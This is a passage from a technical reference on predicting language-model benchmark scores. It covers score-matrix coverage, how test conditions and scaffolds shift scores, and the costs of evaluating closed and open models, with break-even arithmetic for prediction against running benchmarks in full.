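4. They merged duplicates and removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores.

When sources disagreed, the release post took priority, followed by the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and finally the leaderboards. For example, GPT-5.2 has a score of 100 on AIME 2025 from its release post, although a model card gives 99. The released data includes the source of each score, the known settings and any rejected alternatives.

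The raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6%, had a score. Merging different settings of the same model and different versions of the same benchmark left 181 models and 304 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. That left the 84-by-133 matrix, which has 23.3% of its cells filled.

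They also tried other cut-offs and measured BenchPress's error on the scores that remained each time.

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 181 × 304 | 7.6% | 4.9 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | 4.6 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 36.7% | 3.9 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 47.6% | 3.8 |

The stricter cut-offs lower the error partly because they remove the models and benchmarks that are hardest to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos didn't choose the cut-off with the lowest error, and without a cut-off the error rises only to 4.9 points.

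The table is getting emptier as it grows. Between May and August 2026, the number of models in the raw table rose by half, to 283, while the number of benchmarks more than doubled, to 712. Only about 4% of the cells in the August table have a score, and applying the same cut-offs raises the share to only 15%.

### Differences in test conditions

Even with identical prompts, a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs, because its choice of words is partly random. Using different test software can change the score by more than 5 points. The scores in the BenchPress matrix also come from tests with different prompts, reasoning limits and benchmark versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept these differences because requiring identical conditions would leave too few scores.

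Random variation between runs adds a limited amount of error. If its standard deviation is 3 points, a perfect estimate of a model's long-run average would still miss a single published score by a median of 2 points. BenchPress's median error is much larger, at 4.6 points, so most of it must have other causes. Random variation in the probes also partly averages out.

A consistent difference in software does not average out. Suppose the developer's software gives scores a quarter of a standard deviation lower on every probe than the software behind the published results. In the BenchPress worked example, her model's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.55, the coding prediction would fall from 79% to 74%, and her other predictions would fall too. She should therefore run the probes under the same conditions as the source models, as far as the records show them.

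The choice of test software can also change how models rank. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports this for different versions of the MMLU test.

The differences can be even larger on agent benchmarks. Every Eval Ever includes results for two Claude models with two different scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

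| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores far ahead of the other model with Claude Code but behind it with CORE-Agent. A fixed correction for the scaffold can't account for this, because switching scaffolds raises one model's score and lowers the other's. A score matrix with one cell for each model can hold only one of the two results, and BenchPress would learn something different from each.

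### Scores from the companies themselves

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that about four in five scores come from the model provider's own materials, but also that roughly half come from outside the model's own provider. Both can be right only if the first figure includes scores that companies published for their rivals' models, as Moonshot did in its materials for Kimi K2.5. In that case, about half of the scores would come from the model's own maker, three in ten from a competitor, and the rest from leaderboards and other websites.

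A company has an incentive to choose settings that suit its own model, and less reason to take such care with a rival's, so the same model's scores could be too high in one table and too low in another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that companies' own scores may be higher than independent tests would find, but they don't estimate by how much.

The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025 differed from the one people could download. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena's operators that Meta had customised the submitted version to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version and changed its rules. A researcher who had copied the first rating into a score matrix would have put one model's score in another model's row.

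### Cells that are empty for a reason

The usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that the missing cells are a random sample. In these records, popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, while most other combinations are empty. Companies also report scores for new models on different benchmarks from those they used for older models.

Suppose five models would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a new benchmark, but the makers of the two weakest don't publish their results. The average of the known scores is then 70 instead of 60. BenchPress starts from that average, so its prediction for a typical model would be about 10 points too high.

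The accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this error because they hide published scores and then predict them, whereas the developer wants to fill cells that have no published score. A direct check would be to choose some empty cells at random, run those benchmarks and compare the results with the predictions. This would be cheap for multiple-choice benchmarks, but it is only possible for models that are still available.

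### Open models

Researchers can repeat a test on an open-weight model if the result looks wrong, and they can record anything they need, including the probability the model gave each possible answer.

But downloading the same weights doesn't guarantee the same result. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official records. Most of the results agreed closely, but they found three notable kinds of mismatch:

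- On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the two sets of 1,000 questions had nothing in common. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe picked different questions.
- On a reasoning test, the official record for Pythia had only empty answers and a score of zero. Each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop, so it discarded the rest. The rerun used different software to run the model and got low scores above zero.
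- On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. The test uses random sampling, so some disagreement is normal.

The false zeros would distort predictions, because an IRT model fitted to them would underestimate Pythia's ability or overestimate the questions' difficulty. The researchers could trace the fault because HELM had published its logs. A table of aggregate scores would have shown only a low number, which is plausible for a small, old model.

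### Closed models

Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* notes that the models behind an API change over time, so the same test may give a different score later. Dated names reduce the problem because they refer to one version, as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-11-20 does, but some names, such as Google's gemini-2.5-pro, have no date.

Once a closed model is retired, its row in the score matrix gets no new scores. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, one of its GPT-3.5 models, in January 2024, so that model will never have a score on a benchmark from 2026. Old closed models therefore tend to have scores only on old benchmarks. This makes it harder to link old and new benchmarks, because fewer models have scores on both.

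Closed services also return less information. Many don't show a model's full reasoning, so a researcher may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer came from misunderstanding the question or from a slip at the end. Many also don't return the probabilities of the possible answers, which the Anchor Points method needs, so the method can't use such models as sources without changes.

Missing probabilities can also make ordinary scores less comparable. For multiple-choice questions, lm-eval-harness can take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a service returns only text, the tester has to ask the model to write its choice and then find it in the reply. A model may do better under one procedure than the other, so in a table that mixes the two, part of the gap between open and closed models may come from the test method.

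Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop competing models. Using right and wrong marks to predict benchmark scores is a very different activity, and HELM has published closed models' full answers for anyone to download. But the developer works for a company that builds language models, so she has more reason than a university researcher to check the current terms before she collects thousands of answers from a competitor. HELM has stopped adding results, so if she wants item-level records for the latest closed models, she will probably have to collect them herself.

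## What does it cost to collect records from closed and open models?

A developer who collects her own records from a closed model pays its owner by the token. For an open-weight model, she can pay a hosting company by the token or rent hardware by the hour.

### The two formulas

Running a benchmark through an API costs

*items* × *runs* × ( *input tokens* × *input price* + *output tokens* × *output price* )

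The token counts are averages per item. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge several times more for output than for input. Output includes everything a reasoning model writes while working on a problem, even if the provider hides it from the customer. At $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a question with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 0.25 + 3 = 3.25 cents.

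If another AI model grades the answers, the developer also pays for this *judge*. The formula is the same, but the judge's input includes the question, the reference answer and the answer it grades.

Running an open-weight model on rented hardware costs

*GPUs* × *hours* × *price per GPU-hour*

Language models run on chips called GPUs. The hours needed equal the total tokens divided by the tokens the hardware can process per hour.

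### One benchmark at 2026 prices

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can mark without a judge. If every model reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000 for each question, one run of one model takes about 6 million input and 12 million output tokens.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (leading closed model) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $391 |
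| Grok-4.1-Fast (cheap closed model) | up to $0.50 | $0.50 | up to $9 |
| GLM-5.3 (open, through a hosting company) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (smaller open model, hosted) | $0.32 | $2.70 | $34 |

The investor Tunguz gives GPT-5.5's input and output prices in *AI Model Inflation*. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that the output price was still $30 on September 24, 2026. It also lists Grok-4.1-Fast, but only the output price, so the table uses that price for Grok's input too, which gives an upper limit on the cost. The GLM-5.3 prices, from November 2026, come from *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for AI agents. The Qwen prices come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks.

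GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same output price in July 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens and Claude Mythos 5 cost $50. At Mythos 5's price, the output alone would cost about $600.

The developer could also run Qwen3.6-27B herself. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rents for about $2.50 an hour. If the model fits on one H100 and writes 1,000 tokens a second when it works on many questions at once, the run would take 3.3 hours and cost about $8, compared with $34 from the hosting company. Renting the GPU is cheaper as long as the model writes more than about 240 tokens a second. But she would also pay for the time spent loading the model and fixing mistakes, and a larger model needs several GPUs.

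Many open models on leaderboards are fine-tuned versions that no company hosts. *AgentDoG2* prices such a model at its base model's rate, because fine-tuning doesn't change the computation per token. The hosted rate for Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, is $0.02 for input and $0.10 for output, so one MMLU-Pro run would cost about $1.30. For the price of one GPT-5.5 run, the developer could collect records from about 300 models of that size. The low cost is another reason the largest item-level collections consist mostly of open models.

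### Bills for question-and-answer tests

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), API costs in HELM's first full run, in 2022, ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo. The open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each. At $2.50 an hour that would be $1,350 to $10,500, though HELM used older GPUs. Testing 30 models on 42 scenarios cost roughly $100,000 in total.

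Testing saved versions of a model multiplies the cost. The research group EleutherAI released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing every saved version can cost more than training the model.

In April 2025, some models cost far more to test than others. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) estimated the cost of three tests from token counts and the prices on April 23. Arcadia Impact, where the three work, maintains the repository of over 70 tests with the UK AI Security Institute.

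| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (hard tasks for AI assistants) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

GPT-4.5 is closed, and the other two are open-weight models that Abbas and colleagues priced through a hosting service. GPT-4.5 cost 75 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond and 135 times as much on GAIA Level 3. To check new tests, Abbas and colleagues asked contributors to run the whole dataset where feasible, but because of the cost many ran a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20% of the items.

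Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) published itemised costs in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They ran six closed models on 1,854 multiple-choice questions about machine learning and finance, and a seventh model graded the answers.

| Model | Output tokens per question | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,114 | $56.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,026 | $24.59 |
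| GPT-5.4 | 740 | $22.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,081 | $11.02 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2,096 | $6.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6,661 | $5.03 |
| Judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 306 per answer | $3.36 |
| Total | | $129.90 |

Each item-level result cost about 1.2 cents. Output tokens cost $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.6, more than 60 times the $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Opus cost only 11 times as much to run, because Flash Lite generated six times as many tokens.

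The judge read about 20 million tokens, nearly four times as many as the six models together, but accounted for less than 3% of the bill because it was so cheap. With an expensive judge, grading can cost more than running the test. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, an attempt by OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper. According to Hugging Face, grading costs about $830 per paper with o1 as the judge and $66 with the small o3-mini.

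### Reproducing Every Eval Ever

The estimate that Every Eval Ever could save up to $370,000 of repeated work comes from a calculation by Batzner and colleagues. They assumed that each of about 230,000 results came from a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. They calculated the total at three price levels:

- With a very cheap model ($0.10 for input and $0.40 for output) and no judge, each result costs 1.8 cents, for a total of about $4,000.
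- With a mid-priced model ($3 and $15) and a judge that adds 60% to the token count, each costs $0.96, for a total of about $221,000.
- With an expensive model ($5 and $25) and the same judge, each costs $1.60, for a total of about $368,000.

They think the lowest figure is probably unrealistic because people mostly test mid-sized and large models. They also call the whole estimate conservative because it leaves out agent tests, reasoning models, repeat runs, failed attempts and human graders.

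The estimates depend most on the assumption of 20 output tokens per answer, which is enough for a short reply but not for written reasoning. If each answer took 1,000 tokens, the middle estimate would rise from $221,000 to about $5.6 million.

### Bills for agent tests

An agent may take dozens of steps on a single task, so each task costs far more than a single answer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on nine benchmarks under shared conditions. Its 21,730 agent runs with nine models cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per attempt at a task, whereas Islam and colleagues paid 1.2 cents per answer.

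The average hides a very wide range. Hugging Face gives the cheapest and most expensive full run of each HAL benchmark as of April 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers to reproduce | $2 | $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | general assistant tasks | $7.80 | $2,829 |

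The most expensive GAIA run used OpenAI's o3 model and scored 28.5%, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. A run may therefore be expensive only because its agent is inefficient.

Some agent tests also need GPUs even if the model is closed. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours. At Hugging Face's price of $1.50 an hour, that costs $2,700. The API bill for OpenAI's o1-preview brings the total to about $5,500 for one run.

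### Why a lower price can mean a higher bill

The MMLU-Pro example assumed that all models produce the same amount of output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* by running eight reasoning models on nine tasks and recording the actual cost. The table shows three of the tasks and the total for all nine. The list price is the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens.

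| Model | List price | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU-Pro | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $18.40 | $380.60 | $74.00 | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $9.15 | $253.50 | $35.10 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $15.40 | $445.50 | $110.50 | $1,169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $0.75 | $8.11 | $7.84 | $37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $7.68 | $136.50 | $44.40 | $290 |
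| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $11.30 | $176.50 | $219.50 | $643 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $1.09 | $18.70 | $7.32 | $53 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $0.46 | $5.35 | $4.84 | $23 |

Gemini 3 Flash's list price is less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run over the nine tasks and six times as much on MMLU-Pro. If Chen and colleagues ran all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-5.2 wrote at most about 210 tokens per question and Gemini 3 Flash about 6,000. A cost estimate that assumes 1,000 tokens per question for every model can therefore be several times too high or too low.

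The difference comes mostly from reasoning tokens. On one competition mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer by the same method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost two and a half times as much, despite its lower price per token. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, the number of model pairs in which the lower-priced model cost more fell by 70%.

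In a May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues expanded their study to twelve tasks and added agent tasks. Eight models make 28 pairs, so twelve tasks give 336 comparisons. The model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of them, up from 22% in the first version. In agent tasks, one model may also take ten times as many steps as another.

In Chen and colleagues' most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. They imply that Haiku ran without extended reasoning, which makes the gap less impressive. Among models that all used extended reasoning, the largest gap they mention is about six-fold. They also analyse cost separately from accuracy, so a model that costs more may have answered more questions correctly.

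Open-weight models have low prices per token but often use more tokens than closed models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. If GLM-5.3 wrote 4,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000, its MMLU-Pro run would cost $220 instead of $61.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* compares Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.2 on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The Qwen runs cost $1,095 and the GPT-5.2 runs cost $878, although GPT-5.2's output price was more than twice as high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of attempts and Qwen in 33%, so each success cost 19 cents with GPT-5.2 and 33 cents with Qwen.

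### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

Many providers let the customer choose how hard a model should think. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats the combination of model and effort setting as the product a customer buys. Default behavior differs between models, so two sets of records collected at the default are not necessarily comparable. The developer should record the setting with each score and should not use a bill from one setting to estimate the cost of another.

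An agent's scaffold can affect cost more than the model's price does. Exgentic, a project that compares agents, spent $22,000 testing different set-ups and found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks. Every Eval Ever has a smaller example, with three scaffolds running GPT-5.4 on the CocoaBench benchmark.

| Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
| OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
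| Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |

The most expensive scaffold was the least accurate, but the developer may still have to pay for a similar one if it was used to collect the existing records.

### Repeat runs

A model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Hugging Face estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with about $40,000 for one run. It also cites an agent that solved 60% of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, in a single run but only 25% consistently over eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs on fewer than 2% of them. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single run can't distinguish between them.

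Repeat runs don't always improve a score estimate by much. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and a 30% chance in the other half. Its average score over many runs would be 60%. The table gives the standard error in points, both for a developer who cares about these 198 questions and for one who cares about all similar questions.

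| Runs | Relative cost | Error for these 198 questions | Error for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Abbas and colleagues recommend running 100 random questions ten times to measure how much the results vary within and between questions. A developer can stop adding runs once the variation within questions, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variation between them. At that point, most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions, and more runs can't remove it.

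Repeated runs are more useful for item-level records. After eight runs, a source model's record has a success rate for each question instead of a single right or wrong mark, so the data a prediction method learns from is less noisy.

### Discounts, caching and rate limits

Providers commonly offer a 50% discount on *batch* requests, which the customer submits together and gets results for later. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can tell that somebody is testing them. All its experiments come to $9,011 at list price, or $4,505 with every request in a batch. Repeating the main experiments would cost $4,369 at list price, or an estimated $2,627 with only the requests to Anthropic's models sent in batches, as the researchers did.

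Batches suit question-and-answer tests, where each question is independent. They are much less practical for agents, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before.

*Caching* reduces the cost of sending the same text repeatedly. The provider stores the processed start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Li and colleagues, who asked several questions about each long transcript, estimate that caching would cut the input cost of Anthropic's models by 30 to 40% in such runs. Caching saves little on a test with short, unrelated questions.

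Caching can save far more with agents, which usually reread the whole conversation at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million over the 50 steps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* lists GPT-5.2 at $0.87 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million cached ones. At those prices, the reading would cost $2.22 without caching and $0.28 if the provider caches everything the model has already read.

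Those cached-input prices also help explain why GPT-5.2 was cheaper than Qwen3.6-27B on the business tasks. Qwen's new input cost only $0.32, but its cached input cost $0.15, almost twice GPT-5.2's price.

*Rate limits* cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send each minute. They don't change the price per token, but they can slow down a run. The MMLU-Pro example uses about 18 million tokens, so it would take ten hours at 30,000 tokens a minute and nine minutes at 2 million. A developer in a hurry may have to pay for a higher limit or give up the batch discount. With open models, she can rent more GPUs instead. If twice as many GPUs finish in half the time, the cost is the same.

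Even a careful estimate from list prices may not match the invoice. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that the provider charged 4.5 cents for a small set of requests, while estimates from two price lists were 5.6 and 3.3 cents. The two lists disagreed about the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some models had introductory prices that were due to expire.

Several companies may host the same open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that, for many models, listed prices cluster near the official price while speed varies a lot. Choosing a host by price alone therefore saves little on these models, and a slow host can delay a long run.

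### Are records getting cheaper?

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. A million of each costs $2.25 in total with GPT-5 Mini, a much stronger model, which is a fortieth of the GPT-4 price. Running GPT-5 Mini on the nine tasks in Chen and colleagues' first test cost $53.

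Prices for the strongest models have not followed the same path. OpenAI's flagship prices fell to $1.75 and $14 with GPT-5.2, then rose to $5 and $30 with GPT-5.5. Tunguz reports that Google has also raised its prices, while Anthropic has kept prices for its most powerful models steady or lowered them. He lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12, less than half the price of its main rivals.

Models also write far more per question than they used to. If GPT-4 read a 500-token question in 2023 and replied with 20 tokens, that cost 1.6 cents at its launch price. GPT-5.5 costs less per token, but reading the same question and writing 1,000 tokens costs 3.25 cents, twice as much. Agent tests add many more steps, and the repeat runs they need multiply the cost again.

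The developer can now collect records for small or older models very cheaply, including open models that she can run herself. The strongest recent models are the most useful for predicting a new frontier model's scores, but a full set of records for one of them can still cost hundreds of dollars on a single question-and-answer benchmark and thousands on an agent benchmark.

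## When is predicting cheaper than running the benchmark?

If the developer has to buy item-level records, she pays for them before they save her anything. Whether they pay off depends on how many models she will test with them and what she would have done without them. The break-even calculation below is original to this reference.

### The break-even point

Suppose *M* source models each run all *N* items of a benchmark, so the records take *M* × *N* answers. Prediction then spares each target model *d* items. The records have paid for themselves once the number of targets reaches

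*M* × *N* / *d*

If every model costs the same per item, that price cancels out of the comparison and doesn't affect whether predicting is cheaper than running the benchmark.

Collecting records from 40 source models on 1,000 items takes 40,000 answers. If the developer would otherwise run the full benchmark, a method that needs only 50 items saves 950 answers per target model. The total saved reaches 40,000 after about 42 targets.

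But she could also run a random sample, which needs no records. The fair value of *d* is therefore the number of random items that would match the method's accuracy, minus the 50 items that the method runs. A random sample's error falls with the square root of its size, so the matching number is

50 × (random sample's error at 50 items / method's error at 50 items)²

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of eleven methods, the average error for targets that resemble the sources was 4.8 points with a random sample and 2.9 with regression. At those errors, a random sample needs about 137 items to match regression on 50. Using their average error reduction per benchmark, 37.2%, the figure is about 127. If we take 130, regression saves 80 items per target, and the savings cover the cost of the records after 500 targets.

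For targets stronger than every source, only AIPW still helps. Its error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the random sample, so it is about as accurate as a random sample of 66 items. This saves 16 items per target, and it breaks even at 2,500 targets.

The square-root rule fits the published errors fairly well. It predicts random-sample errors of 3.4 points at 100 items and 2.4 at 200, and the measured errors were 3.3 and 2.1. The measured errors fall a little faster because 200 items are a large part of a small benchmark, so the rule makes the prediction methods look slightly better than they are. The 2,500 figure is less certain because it depends on the 16, which is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Rounding in the published errors alone could move the 2,500 anywhere from about 2,100 to 3,100.

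Forty source models may also be too few for that accuracy. The regression test used at least 62 on every benchmark, and using 62 here would raise the break-even point from 500 targets to 775.

The break-even point changes if the developer runs more of the benchmark on each target model. On a 1,000-item benchmark, 450 items with CollabEval, the method from Fisch and colleagues, match about 600 random ones. That saves about 150 items per target, so it would take about 270 targets to make up for running 40 source models on the full benchmark. The developer would still have to run 450 items on each target.

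### When prices differ

If source and target models have different prices, the break-even number of targets is multiplied by the source price divided by the target price. In the MMLU-Pro example, a GPT-5.5 run cost about 6 times as much as a GLM-5.3 run and 300 times as much as a run of the very small Qwen3.5-2B. The table shows how many targets the developer needs to break even at those ratios.

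| Alternative to prediction | Items spared per target | Same price | Target costs 6 times as much | Target costs 300 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 950 | 42 | 7 | under 1 |
| Random sample, target resembles sources | 80 | 500 | 83 | 2 |
| Random sample, target stronger than sources | 16 | 2,500 | 417 | 8 |

A cheap open model that costs 300 times less than the target is unlikely to resemble it, so the bottom row is the relevant one for such sources. Even that row may be too optimistic, because the lowest-scoring source models helped least in the CollabEval tests. If very weak sources saved only 4 items instead of 16, the number of targets needed would rise from 8 to 33.

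The developer needs more targets to break even if her own model costs less to run than the models she buys answers from. If she runs her model on her own hardware and answers from closed models cost six times as much, she needs 3,000 targets instead of 500.

### When the records are free

When the records are free, such as those from HELM or the Open LLM Leaderboard, prediction saves money from the first target model, if it is more accurate than an estimate from a random sample of the same size. The same is true when the evaluator had to test the source models in full anyway. If ten groups split the bill, each needs a tenth as many targets to break even. Hugging Face argues that reusing results could save more than any method of shrinking benchmarks, because laboratories, academics and auditors now pay separately for overlapping runs.

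Even when the records are free, using them may not be worth the effort on a question-and-answer benchmark. A GPT-5.5 answer in the earlier example cost 3.25 cents, so skipping 80 questions saves $2.60 per target and skipping 16 saves 52 cents. If an engineer spends a day cleaning up old log files, it would take hundreds of targets to save as much as her pay for that day.

By the same comparison, cross-benchmark prediction doesn't always save money. BenchPress uses free public scores, so its only cost is running the probes. If the developer was going to run her five probes anyway, the other forty estimates are free. If she runs them only to make the predictions, the cheap probe set takes roughly 2,000 items, even when she samples only 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Running 50 random items from each of the forty missing benchmarks also takes 2,000 items, and gives about the same median error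 with fewer very large misses. In that case, prediction saves nothing unless some of the forty benchmarks are expensive. At HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, 50 agent tasks cost $92, while 2,000 ordinary questions at 3.25 cents each cost $65.

### When the records go stale

Old source models are worse at predicting new models, so the developer has to keep buying records. If she replaces half of her 40 source models every year, she needs 250 targets a year just to cover the cost of the replacements when regression works, and 1,250 when only AIPW works.

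She could instead run some of her own targets in full and add them to the records. Each full run takes 870 more items than a 130-item random sample, which is as many as regression saves on 11 other targets. If she runs more than about one target in twelve in full, regression no longer saves her any items.

A team that tests all the time can reach these numbers, though somebody who tests a few models a year can't. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers rerun a 519-question benchmark after changes, which takes about three hours each time. She and Lin used 287 earlier runs as records and predicted the scores of the next 287. After 200 questions, adaptive testing with several abilities missed the full score by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.79 for 200 random questions. Judging by their random-sampling results,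 about 330 random questions would have been as accurate as the adaptive test.

That saves 130 questions per run, so if the team had done the 287 runs only to collect data for prediction, it would have taken about 1,150 more runs to save as many questions as those had used. But the runs came from ordinary development, which generates tens of thousands of evaluation runs. The targets were also versions of one agent, which is close to the ideal case for prediction.

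Even so, the team deployed a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty. It was less accurate than the best adaptive method but easier to operate, and as little as one day of records was enough to choose the questions.

### Why agent benchmarks save less

The largest savings on record come from benchmarks that were much bigger than necessary. In 2023, HELM ranked models on about 65,000 examples. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) found that the ranking hardly changed with a tenth of the examples in each scenario, and that even with a 400th, models stayed in roughly the same small groups. Dropping whole scenarios changed the ranking much more.

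They turned this into Flash-HELM, which spends the most computation on the models near the top:

1. Test the new model on a sample of 20 examples and estimate its rank.
2. If the rank is clearly too low to justify a larger sample, stop.
3. Otherwise repeat with 50, 200 and 1,000 examples, and finally with everything.

On seven models not used to design the method, the ranks were close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation. Most of this saving comes from sampling the examples rather than from using other models' answers. If a model is right 60% of the time, testing it on 650 examples, a hundredth of 65,000, estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 1.9 points.

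A benchmark with only 50 agent tasks can't be shrunk a hundredfold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests a filter on eight agent benchmarks with 45 to 307 tasks each. The filter keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved, because these separate agents best. It removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, making them roughly 2 to 3.5 times smaller. On the eighth, SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell in that range, so the filter was useless there.

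Results on one agent task are also less useful for predicting results on another. Across agents, the average correlation between two tasks ran from 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the benchmark. Scores are even harder to predict for agents that use a new scaffold. The best selection methods reached an average R² of 0.90 for predicted scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 0.65 when he left out every agent that used a particular scaffold. The rankings were much less affected, with about 90% of pairs of agents still in the right order in the second test.

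Ndzomga concludes that operators should report rankings from the reduced set, not scores. Raw scores on the most informative tasks can be far off because, as in adaptive testing, those tasks are a poor sample of the whole benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) ran the 20% of tasks with past pass rates closest to half and used the agent's raw success rate to estimate its full-benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified the median error was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks, and this method did worse than random selection on eight of ten benchmarks.

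The filter needs full runs from 5 to 10 agents for a first estimate of the pass rates, and about 15 for a stable one. By the break-even formula, 15 full runs break even after about 26 agents if the filter removes 58% of the tasks, the median in Ndzomga's tests. A public leaderboard can reach that number, but a team testing three agents is better off running the full benchmark. A random set of tasks of the same size sometimes works as well as the filter. On Terminal-Bench, 39 random tasks ranked agents as well as the filter did, on average, but on CORE-Bench Hard, with 14 tasks, the filter was clearly better.

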